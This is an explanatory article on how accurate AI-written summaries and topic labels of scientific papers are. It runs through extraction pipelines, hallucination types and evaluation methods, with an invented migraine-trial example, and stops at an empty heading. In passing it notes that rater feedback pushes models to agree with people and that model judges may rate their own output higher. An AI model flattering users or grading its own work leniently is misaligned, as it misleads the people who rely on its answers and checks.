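# How reliable are AI-written summaries and topic labels for scientific papers?

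## From a paper to a summary and a topic label

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise scientific papers and label them by topic in bulk. People use a summary to learn what a paper found or to decide whether to open it. A topic label is a word or short phrase, such as "migraine", that lets search engines group papers by subject and lets universities count their publications on each subject.

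Heckel (2026), in *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, announced that the company SciSummary was processing more than 300,000 papers for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The University of Latvia Library's user guide, *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, lists the maximum summary length as 100 words in search results and 400 on an article's own page.

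In December 2025, the ACM's website began to show these summaries by default, with the authors' own abstracts behind a tab. Authors complained, and the ACM soon made the abstracts the default again. Nelson (2026), a member of the board that advises on the site, describes this in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* Nelson suspects that researchers judge machine summaries most harshly in their own field, where they can see the flaws, and more kindly the further a paper is from what they know. Nelson admits that the evidence is anecdotal, but if this is right, the readers who rely most on a summary are also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

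### The parts of a paper

Most papers that report an experiment follow the same order. They begin with a title and an abstract, which is a paragraph of around two hundred words. In the introduction, the authors explain why they asked their question. They describe how they investigated it in the methods section and what they measured in the results section. In the discussion, they interpret the results and usually state the study's limitations, which are reasons not to rely too heavily on the findings. The paper ends with a list of references.

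A paper's abstract is already a summary. It exists to help people decide whether to read the rest, and many read only the abstract. The people who write it want others to read and cite their work.

In an invented example, doctors at one specialist headache clinic tested lomavine, a drug intended to prevent migraine. They recruited 120 adults and gave half of them the drug and half a placebo (a dummy pill) for twelve weeks. Migraine days fell by 2.1 a month in the lomavine group and by 1.2 in the placebo group, so the drug's estimated effect is 0.9 fewer migraine days a month, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.7. This means the data fit almost no effect about as well as they fit an effect nearly twice the estimate. The estimated benefit is modest for people who began with about nine migraine days a month.

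The difference was larger, 1.8 days, among the 34 participants whose migraines come with aura (visual disturbances, typically before the headache). The authors had not planned to look at this subgroup, and they call the comparison exploratory in the results section. In the discussion, they acknowledge that twelve weeks is too short to show whether the benefit lasts, and that patients at a specialist clinic may not resemble migraine patients in general.

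The abstract gives the fall in each group, the 0.9-day difference and the aura result. It leaves out the word "exploratory" and both limitations, so some information is lost before any AI is involved.

### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*. A token is a short word, a punctuation mark, or a fragment of a longer word, so "lomavine" might take three. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

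The *prompt* is the text the user supplies at the start. For a summary, it might be the instruction "Summarise this paper in one paragraph", followed by the paper. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can handle at once, counting both prompt and output. Current chatbots have room for a whole paper, but smaller systems often do not. The US National Library of Medicine labels biomedical papers with a set of small models. According to its *Supplemental Q&A from February 28, 2024 NLM Office Hours* (2024), one model accepts at most 64 tokens of title and 768 of abstract, and two others accept at most 512 tokens in total.

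*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the program chooses less probable tokens. Suppose the text so far is "Patients on lomavine had", and the model gives "fewer" a probability of 0.6, "significantly" 0.3 and "slightly" 0.1. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). With T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. With T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and with T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the program chooses "fewer" practically every time. A low temperature therefore makes the output more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. Here, "slightly" is arguably the best word for an effect of 0.9 days, but the program will rarely choose it at a low temperature.

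This procedure does not check the finished sentence against the paper. Having the paper's text in the prompt makes matching words more probable, often much more so. But the model was also trained on many other trial reports, and plenty of those contain phrases like "the benefit persisted at follow-up". Such a phrase is a likely continuation after a sentence about a drug that worked, even if nobody followed up the patients in this trial. It will also be grammatical and in the right register, because predicting likely text produces fluent sentences.

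Training makes the problem worse. Many continuations of a text may be reasonable, but ordinary training rewards only the one that occurred. *BOW* (2025) gives the example of "Mary is a", which either "nurse" or "doctor" could follow. A model that already leans towards "nurse" can learn to treat it as the only answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that grading also encourages guessing. If a test gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Developers tune models to do well on such tests, so the models keep guessing. If such a model is given only the lomavine abstract and asked for a summary with a line on long-term benefit, it may make that line up.

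*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and others that no language model can avoid false output across all possible inputs. The proof leaves open how rare errors could become on the narrower job of summarising a paper the model has been given. The second is the later stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The same review also includes more hopeful evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of how uncertain they are, at least on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

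### From the file to the paragraph

The lomavine paper starts out as a PDF, a format that records where to print each character on a page. Software has to work out from those positions where words begin and end and in what order to read them. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) describes this step as difficult and prone to error. If the software misreads a table, it can attach the 2.1 and the 1.2 to the wrong groups, and a model that copies the result perfectly will still be wrong about the trial.

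Next, someone has to decide how much of the text to give the model, and services differ on this. bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review, chose the full text. *Broadening audience, increasing understanding* (2023), a post on the French research-information blog LaLIST, quotes bioRxiv's announcement, which promised three summaries for every new paper: one for readers with little or no scientific training, one for scientists in other fields and one for experts. bioRxiv may no longer summarize every new paper, since in May 2026 Nelson found a recent one without any summaries.

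Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, publishes one-sentence summaries called TLDRs ("too long; didn't read"). Kinney and colleagues explain that the institute produces them with BART, a 2019 language model that it trained on example summaries and, because such examples are scarce, on paper titles as well. The platform extracts the full text of each paper where it can, but a TLDR typically draws on the abstract, introduction and conclusion.

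The abstract of the lomavine trial omits both limitations, so a model given only the abstract can't report them except by a lucky guess, whatever its instructions. A model given the full text can report them, but may still leave them out.

The prompt also sets the length and the audience. The model has to leave out most of the paper, so it must in effect rank the content to decide what to keep. For one bioRxiv paper on proteins, Nelson counted 219 words in the authors' abstract, 107 in the summary for experts and 88 in the one for general readers. A summary that short can easily omit a qualifier such as "exploratory".

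The last step is writing the summary. An extractive summary copies sentences from the source unchanged, but language models mostly write abstractive ones. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) explain in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that abstractive summaries paraphrase and generalise, and sometimes add material with no basis in the source. Copying is safer, but a summariser could still mislead readers by copying the sentence about aura and leaving out the caveat that the comparison was exploratory.

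Suppose the model returns this:

"Lomavine prevents migraine, which affects about one person in seven. In a twelve-week trial, people taking it had 2.1 fewer migraine days a month than people taking a placebo, and the benefit lasted. The drug works best in patients with aura."

### What is wrong with the summary

The paragraph reads well. It is also deliberately bad, so as to have one of nearly everything.

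*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the source text supports the statements in its summary. A statement that the source contradicts or does not contain is a *hallucination*. The 2.1 in the second sentence is a contradicted claim because it is the fall within the lomavine group, whereas the difference from placebo was 0.9. "One person in seven" is an unsupported claim because the paper contains no such figure.

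The distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the source and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. The 2.1 would be intrinsic and the one in seven extrinsic. They classify hallucinations by where the material comes from, so their categories don't always match the split between contradicted and unsupported claims. One of their intrinsic examples is a summary that called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". The name and the office both appear in the article, but nothing in it confirms the combination.

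They also offered an explanation for why models add information that isn't in the article. The models in their study learned from sentences that journalists had written to introduce the articles, and those sentences often contained true details missing from the articles. Training rewarded the models for matching the journalists' words, even when the articles didn't contain those details.

*Factuality* is the degree to which a summary's statements are true, whether or not they appear in the source. The one-in-seven figure is about right for how common migraine is, so the claim is factual but unfaithful. If the trial's statistician had made an error and the true difference was 0.5 days, a summary that reported the paper's figure of 0.9 would be faithful but not factual.

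There is some dispute about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues favoured accepting them where they improve a summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledges that they could help. That seems reasonable for a sports report but is harder to accept for a scientific paper, because readers will take every sentence of the summary as something the authors found or at least vouched for, and may cite them for it.

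An *overstatement* reports a result as stronger, more certain or more widely applicable than the authors did. "Prevents migraine" overstates a reduction of less than a day a month. "Works best in patients with aura" presents an unplanned comparison among 34 people as a settled fact about the drug. The summary's opening sentence also extends the finding from the patients of one specialist clinic to everyone with migraine, a kind of overstatement called *overgeneralisation*. An *omission* is something important in the paper that the summary leaves out, here the clinic and the size of the trial.

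"The benefit was lasting" is the hardest phrase to classify. It is unsupported by the abstract, which doesn't cover whether the benefit lasted, but it conflicts with the full paper, where the authors warn that twelve weeks is too short to tell. Similarly, the missing limitations are omissions if the summary is compared with the paper, but they aren't the summariser's fault if it is compared with the abstract. Any faithfulness score therefore depends on which text the scorer compares the summary with, as well as on the scoring method.

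The usual remedy is *grounding*, which means giving the model the source text and requiring it to base its output on that text, for instance by telling it to use nothing else and to point to a passage for each statement. Grounding is meant to make the output faithful, but it doesn't guarantee this. A model with the full lomavine paper in its prompt and strict instructions can still write 2.1 where it should write 0.9.

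### The label

A topic label gives far less information than a summary. A label such as "Migraine" has no room for the size of the effect or the limitations, so it cannot overstate a result, but it can put the paper under the wrong topic, or under one too broad or too narrow to be useful.

Some systems choose each label from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of terms with defined meanings. Others let the model write its own label, so the lomavine paper might be labeled "migraine prevention" on one run and "headache drugs" on the next.

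The large public services choose topics from fixed lists, based on very little text. OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, has a list of 4,516 topics and assigns up to three to each work. According to its documentation page, *Topics*, a language model has assigned them since October 2026, using the title, the abstract and the name of the journal or repository. The National Library of Medicine's system also works without the full text, using the title, the abstract, the journal name and the years of publication and indexing (*MTIX*, 2024).

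The title and abstract are often enough to identify a paper's topic. In the lomavine paper, for example, "migraine" will appear there several times. Labelling is more likely to go wrong for subjects that come up only in the body of a paper. The National Library of Medicine reports that its system can predict some of these from the abstract alone because it has learned which subjects tend to occur together. A correct prediction lets searchers find a paper they would otherwise have missed, but a wrong one labels the paper with a subject that isn't in it, an error similar to an unsupported claim in a summary.

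Errors in the summary can also carry over to the label. If a system assigns the label from the summary alone, the sentence about aura may lead it to file the lomavine trial under "migraine with aura", a condition that 86 of the trial's 120 participants did not have.

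## How errors in summaries are measured

A patient reader can find every error in the lomavine summary by checking it against the paper. Researchers who compare models, or compare abstract-only input with full-text input, have to check hundreds or thousands of summaries, so they mostly rely on software and increasingly on other language models. Some of these methods cannot detect false statements.

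### Word overlap

The standard automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words. In its simplest form, it is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

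Suppose the reference is "Lomavine reduced migraine days by 0.9 a month compared with placebo". One model writes the same sentence but with 2.1 instead of 0.9. Ten of the eleven words match, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.91. Another model writes "People given the drug had about one day less of migraine each month than people given the dummy pill". This is correct, but it shares only "migraine" and "month" with the reference, so it scores 0.18.

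ROUGE misses the false number because it compares the summary with a reference summary, not with the paper. If the reference contains a claim that is missing from the paper, repeating that claim raises a model's score. BERTScore, a later method, compares numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words, so it penalizes paraphrases less, but it still compares the summary with a reference.

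ROUGE scores also depend on how the reference summaries are worded. Katwe and colleagues ran a small test with older models on two sets of 50 news articles. One model, BART, took about 97% of its words from the article in both sets, while another, Pegasus, reworded more freely. Where the references were loosely worded, Pegasus scored 0.48 on ROUGE-1 and BART scored 0.20. The ranking reversed where the references stayed close to the articles, with BART at 0.39 and Pegasus at 0.20.

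ROUGE is easier to defend as a rough measure of content. *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way for summaries of medical abstracts and measures faithfulness separately.

### Entailment

Detecting a false statement in a summary requires comparing the summary with its source. Entailment scoring does this with a model trained on pairs of texts, each consisting of a premise and a hypothesis. The model estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For summaries, the premise comes from the source and the hypothesis from the summary.

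Early attempts did barely better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the failure to length, since developers train entailment models mostly on single sentences. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a whole article entailed a whole summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. For the same example, the entailment scores were:

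| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest score in each column. Here those scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, it would score 0.985. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the scores in a column. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections of news summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good summaries that the method passes and the share of bad ones that it catches, so guessing gives 50%.

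Keeping only the best match can give a low score to a summary sentence that correctly combines facts from two parts of a paper, because no single source sentence entails all of it. The reverse error, a high score for a wrong claim, matters more for scientific papers. If one sentence in the abstract supports a claim, the claim scores high even when the results section contradicts it.

The trained version's scores are also hard to interpret on their own, and they are better suited to ranking systems than to counting errors. In PERCS, the leading combinations of model and prompt scored between 0.26 and 0.39, but these scores are not the share of sentences that the abstracts supported.

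Researchers still use entailment models. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied one to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and counted a sentence as faithful if the model gave a probability above 0.5 that the trial's whole record entailed it. Laban and colleagues had found in pilot tests that entailment models fail on documents of 50 sentences or more, so the scores for longer records may be unreliable.

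### Splitting a summary into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits a text into *atomic claims*, each stating one fact, and checks every claim against a chosen source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. The method checks claims instead of whole sentences because a sentence can be partly right. The study found that sentences by ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

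Min and colleagues tried this on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. A model split each biography into claims, one group of people corrected the splits, and another group checked the claims. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in InstructGPT's biographies, 58.3% in ChatGPT's and 71.5% in those from Perplexity, which could search the web. The work cost about $4 per biography. They then built an automatic version, in which software retrieves relevant passages and a language model helps decide whether they support each claim. Its estimates of a system's overall score had an error rate below 2%. The overall estimate can be this close even if some individual verdicts are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

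*OpenFActScore* (2025), the open-source successor to FActScore, restates the original's three assumptions: whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, all claims matter equally, and the source does not conflict with itself. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well, but a scientific paper can break all three. People could disagree about whether the lomavine abstract supports "works best in patients with aura". FActScore would count a wrong effect size no more heavily than a wrong recruitment date. An abstract can also conflict with the rest of the paper.

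Splitting a text into claims can also go wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity and received the Nobel Prize. If the sentence is split at "and", the second half becomes "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which can't be checked without knowing who "He" is, so the system replaces "He" with the name. Such faults seem uncommon. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims extracted by a model and found that one misstated the original text and 13 needed more context to make sense. Some systems also set aside material that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical examples, because counting it as unsupported would be unfair. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a tool called VeriScore for this.

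A subtler fault in splitting is losing the relation between two facts. The annotation guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) require a split to preserve causes, comparisons and conditions. For example, a careless split of the false comparison with placebo in the lomavine summary produces "people taking lomavine had 2.1 fewer migraine days a month" and "people taking lomavine did better than people taking a placebo". A checker could pass both, since the first matches the fall within the lomavine group, and so miss the error.

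### Two formulas and the choice of text

With the paper as the source, the FActScore calculation gives a measure of faithfulness:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

It takes no account of omissions. A summary consisting only of "Researchers tested lomavine in people with migraine" would score a perfect 1.0. *Coverage* measures the other side:

coverage = key points included in the summary ÷ all key points in the paper

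Someone first has to list the key points, and a list based on the lomavine abstract would omit the trial's limitations. Some methods use questions instead of a list. Laban and colleagues describe one that measures faithfulness by generating questions from the summary and checking whether the answers in the source match those in the summary. Another generates the questions from the source, which is closer to measuring coverage.

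The choice of text affects faithfulness just as much. A better summary of the lomavine paper might make ten claims. The abstract supports claims 1 to 8. Claims 9 and 10 are the two limitations, which appear only in the discussion. Claim 8 might also give a drop-out rate of 5%, copied correctly from the abstract, where it is a misprint for the 15% reported in the results section.

When the summary is checked against the abstract, eight of its ten claims are supported, giving a faithfulness of 0.8. This check counts the two limitations as hallucinations and accepts the wrong drop-out rate. When the summary is checked against the whole paper, with the body taking priority where it disagrees with the abstract, nine claims are supported and the score is 0.9. The limitations are then accepted, and the drop-out rate is the only unsupported claim. Readers therefore cannot interpret a reported "faithfulness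 0.8" unless the study names the text it used for checking.

Checking each summary against the input its model received tests whether the model kept to that input, but it can mislead when comparing inputs. For example, a model given the abstract might write only claims 1 to 8, while a model given the full paper writes all ten, with the correct drop-out rate of 15%.

| Text used for checking | Summary from the abstract | Summary from the full paper |
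|---|---|---|
| Each model's own input | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abstract | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Full paper | 0.88 | 1.0 |

The same two summaries can tie, or either can win, depending on how errors are measured. The last row is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know what the paper found.

### How well human checkers agree

Researchers test automatic methods against people's verdicts, so those verdicts need to be reliable. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two checkers agree, but it can flatter them. If each checker passes 90% of summaries at random, they will agree 82% of the time. A statistic called kappa (κ) corrects for this:

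κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the four news collections where Laban and colleagues could calculate it, κ ranged from 0.53 to 0.80. Another collection's creators labelled the summaries themselves because the crowd workers they had tried disagreed too often.

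People who check summaries can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people pass a summary when most of it is right. They took four collections in which people had already labelled each summary as a whole, and had five language models judge every sentence. In two collections, the human labels tracked the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they tracked the usual rule, whichever model judged the sentences. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

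Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The review was small, but it suggests that a method can agree closely with human labels by missing errors that people also missed.

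Specialists can agree much more closely when they use a detailed scheme for classifying errors. For PERCS, GPT-4 wrote four summaries of each of 500 medical abstracts, one each for lay readers, pre-medical students, researchers in other fields and medical experts. Two physicians checked and corrected all 2,000 summaries using eleven error types. Some are specific to simplified medical writing, such as wrong definitions and misleading synonyms ("painkillers" for anti-inflammatory drugs). Others include omissions, contradictions and "jumping to conclusions", which corresponds to overstatement.

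The physicians first practised on 32 summaries and discussed their differences. On a further 420 sentences, their agreement was 0.992 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. This very high agreement shows what training and shared rules can achieve, but two untrained physicians might not agree as well. The physicians checked the summaries only against the abstracts, so they would have accepted the misprinted drop-out rate and marked the limitations as additions.

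### An error scheme built with scientists

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, developed a scheme for systems that answer questions about papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about papers of their own and commented on the answers. Together with a third scientist, a model developer and a specialist in human–computer interaction, they sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories:

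- incorrect answers, such as a misreading of the paper or a wrong detail;
- hallucinations, including invented terms, numbers and citation details;
- incomplete answers, from a missing detail to a missed main point;
- misunderstood questions;
- failures to combine several papers, for example by crediting one with another's method;
- formatting problems, including wordiness and wrong notation;
- system failures, such as not retrieving the relevant passage.

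The scheme treats incorrectness and incompleteness as separate faults, so an answer can have one without the other, much as a faithful summary can have low coverage. In one example, the system correctly named four measurements of microphone performance but left out the conditions under which the researchers made them. The experts considered the answer misleading because of this omission.

Ten other scientists then tested the scheme on answers about papers they had written, first commenting freely and then using a checklist. Before using the checklist, all ten noticed misinterpretations of their work, and eight noticed that an answer had missed a paper's main point. Only one noticed false citation details at that stage, after spotting a mistake in their own name. Eight found such details with the checklist.

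Participants always used the checklist second, so some of that gain may come from looking again. The system also ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small, old model, so the error counts are weak evidence about current models. But the participants were reading about their own papers, and most still missed errors they could have found by looking up a reference. Experts asked whether a summary "looks right" are likely to comment on its science and much less on its details.

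### Whether readers' impressions track accuracy

Most people read a summary without a checklist or the paper in front of them. Two studies from 2026 tested such readers' impressions, but neither checked the texts for errors.

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts of 15 published studies. Each study had its original abstract and three that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote from the body of the paper. The urologists correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They agreed with each other no more than expected by chance (κ = −0.009), and those who felt confident were right no more often.

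Hack and colleagues measured how well the reviewers agreed on quality and credibility using the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters consistently separate the same texts and near 0 when they do not. It was 0.250 for quality and 0.057 for credibility. These values are for the average rating of all eight reviewers, so a single reviewer's rating is even less reliable. If the 60 abstracts differed much in accuracy, at least some of the reviewers' credibility ratings must have failed to reflect it. But the abstracts may all have been about equally accurate, which would have left few differences for the reviewers to agree on.

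Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, surveyed 69 people with some training in machine learning or related subjects. Participants read original abstracts, abstracts that the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and originals that the model edited. Those who had to guess the source did no better than chance, and recognised only 3 of 33 fully AI-written abstracts.

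Other participants were told the source in advance, and they trusted the human and edited abstracts more. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the human abstracts was 0.38 among people who had to guess the source and 0.78 among people who knew it. For the edited abstracts, the averages were 0.28 and 0.83. Trust in the fully AI-written abstracts hardly differed between the two groups. Some of the gap may be chance, because different people took part in each condition. But knowing who wrote an abstract doesn't make its statements more accurate, so the result is a reason not to use trust ratings in place of checking.

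### Language models as judges

A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. When it grades faithfulness, its prompt usually contains the source, either the summary or a single claim from it, and an instruction to decide whether the source supports that text. Using a model judge is far cheaper than employing physicians, and the judge can output an explanation of its verdict.

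Judge models vary in how often they agree with people. In *Averaging Bias*, an annotator checked 492 sentences and disagreed with the best of the five judges on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the collection, and with the weakest on up to 29%. These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better. Still, an error rate of 10% means about one wrong verdict in a summary of ten claims, which is enough to change the score by 0.1, the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 in the example above. Averaging over many summaries reduces random errors but doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one kind of summary.

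On some tasks, automated judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with one another. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which evaluates AI-written surveys of research literature, reports an average agreement (κ) of 0.646 between its judge and people, compared with 0.696 between people. The judge's scores also barely changed when it graded the same work again. This consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the scores are correct, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

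A judge can agree with human annotators in most cases and still miss most of the errors. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tested AI judges on 130 short descriptions of a coding model's goals, a task that differs from summarising but also requires verdicts on faithfulness. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators in 93.8% of cases, but the annotators had accepted 122 of the descriptions and GPT-5 accepted almost everything. It caught only one of the eight they had not accepted, and its κ was 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher agreement rate of 96.2%, but it caught six of the eight and its κ was 0.69. Most summaries by current models are largely correct, so a study of their faithfulness can easily run into the same problem and should report how many of the known errors its judge caught.

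A judge may also rate its own output more highly, since a phrase it was likely to write may also be one it accepts when grading. PERCS offers indirect evidence that self-assessment is a weak check. In one test, models criticised and revised their own summaries until they found nothing more to correct. For summaries aimed at medical experts, GPT-4o's SummaC score fell from 0.33 to 0.29. SummaC may have penalised harmless rewording, so the revised summaries weren't necessarily worse, but there was no sign that they were more faithful. Using a judge from a different developer is a sensible precaution.

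Summaries of long papers are harder to judge than summaries of abstracts. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, had GPT-4o judge summaries that people had already checked, giving it the whole source documents. Its balanced accuracy was 80.1% on 40 summaries of medical papers from the PubMed database, but only 57.6% on 146 summaries of papers from arXiv, a preprint website, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o is now an old model and current judges may do better, but a study should test its judge on full papers before using it to check summaries of them.

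The order of the source text also affected the checkers' accuracy. Wan and colleagues rearranged the sections or documents so that those most similar to the summary came first, in the middle or last. The largest shift in accuracy ranged from 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points across five collections. They recommend scoring each section separately and keeping the highest score, so that the order has no effect. This raised the accuracy of MiniCheck, a smaller model built for checking claims, from 50.0% to 62.3% on the arXiv papers, but it slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy.

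Keeping the highest score reintroduces SummaC's weakness. In the ten-claim example, the abstract supports the wrong drop-out rate and the discussion supports both limitations, so every claim has support somewhere in the paper. The summary would score 1.0 despite an error that can be found only by checking the full paper.

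## Invented and wrong statements

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) gave five models the full text of their own paper, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, before publication and asked each for an abstract. None of the models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) could have been trained on the paper. They told the models to preserve technical terms and numbers and to make no claims that went beyond the paper. Liu and colleagues still found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. The paper includes many model names, statistics and scoring methods, so the models had many details to get wrong.

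### How false statements arise

Some errors are simple swaps. Gemini wrote "FactCheck" for FaStFact, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues used to check claims. Claude gave the number of writing-style measures in the paper as eight instead of seven. Claude also wrote that the researchers had measured agreement between their raters with Cohen's kappa, when they had used Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa is better known, so it probably appeared more often in the model's training data in sentences about agreement.

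The same sentence in Claude's abstract merges two rules. Liu and colleagues reminded raters of the guidelines whenever agreement fell below 0.70, and they dropped any rater whose scores correlated with the others' at less than 0.60. Claude wrote that a threshold of 0.7 was "required for inclusion", which combines the number from the first rule with the penalty from the second. Their list of errors mentions the wrong statistic but not the merged rules. Errors like this are easy to miss because a reader who looks for each part will find it in the paper. The false 2.1 in the lomavine summary is the same kind of error.

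Models also add details that are not in the paper. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the summaries so that judges could not favour one for its position in the list. GPT wrote in its abstract that they controlled for "verbosity bias", a preference for longer texts, through "output-length normalization". They did not, but other researchers who use model judges do correct for length, and GPT may have added a step that such papers often contain. Qwen wrote that the human summaries' lead was largest on one checking method, SAFE, at 0.08 to 0.13, but the paper gives only a single range, 0.04 to 0.13, for four methods together.

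Qwen's abstract also describes SAFE as a method that checks claims by searching the web repeatedly. This is true of SAFE in general, but Liu and colleagues had modified it for this study to use the source document as well, so the description is incomplete. Details that explain a term can be incomplete for a particular paper even when they are correct elsewhere.

One of the eight errors is debatable. Liu and colleagues had the models grade one another's summaries, leaving out each model's grades of its own work, and then tested the effect of including them. Gemini wrote that including them mainly inflates the models' scores for informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues count this as a reversed finding, because the inflation changed who came out ahead only on coherence and conciseness. But in their table, the human lead shrank most on faithfulness, by an average of 0.14 points across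 the five models, compared with 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. Someone checking Gemini's claim against the table could reasonably have accepted it.

### How often models make them

Five abstracts of one paper can't give an error rate, and the larger studies count errors in different ways.

*Trial Files* (Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a newsletter that uses OpenAI models to summarise clinical trial abstracts for hospital doctors. One author checked 30 summaries from September and October 2025, when the newsletter was using GPT-4o mini, against the abstracts. The check covered seven points: sample size, patients, treatment, comparator (what the control group received), primary outcome, blinding and placebo. One sample size, two comparators and one primary outcome were wrong.

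That is four errors in about 200 checks, a good result for a small model. But 30 summaries is a small sample. If the true error rate on any one point were 10%, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding no errors on that point. The seven points also left out the size of the treatment's effect, so a summary with the false lomavine figure might have passed.

*Sci-Surf* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that recommends new computer science papers and writes a blog-style digest of each full paper, covering its methods, figures, results and outlook. The team had another model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, compare 1,000 digests with the papers and sort the unsupported or inconsistent statements into critical errors, which substantially misrepresent the paper, and minor ones, such as imprecise phrasing.

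Digests by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, averaged 0.22 critical and 0.76 minor errors, so at most 22 digests in 100 contained a critical error, and fewer if some contained several. Two Qwen models averaged more than two critical errors per digest. The Gemini figures are for structured text that Guo and colleagues extracted from the web versions of papers. When Gemini worked from PDFs instead, it averaged 0.43 critical errors per digest.

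Three users of the service then each checked 30 digests using the same error categories. Their verdicts correlated with the detector's at 0.61, and κ was 0.45, which is only moderate agreement. That is enough to make the large gap between Gemini and Qwen believable, but the exact counts are less certain. Guo and colleagues don't report what share of the real errors the detector caught.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) measured errors per claim. Ten models from 2024, ranging from GPT-4o to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, summarised the titles and abstracts of prostate cancer papers. Five models then checked every claim, and a claim counted as a hallucination if at least three rejected it. The hallucination rate was 9.6%, or about two claims in a summary containing twenty.

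Stenzl and colleagues tested the panel by having GPT-4o alter claims slightly, moderately or to the point of contradiction. The checkers accepted altered claims more often when the alterations were smaller. This matters for scientific papers, where a slightly wrong number is a typical error. The panel agreed fairly well with a panel of human experts (κ = 0.67 at the best setting), while agreement among the experts was 0.43.

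These rates can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and models differed. A digest of a full paper contains many more claims than a newsletter item, and the model has far more material to confuse when writing it.

### People and models compared

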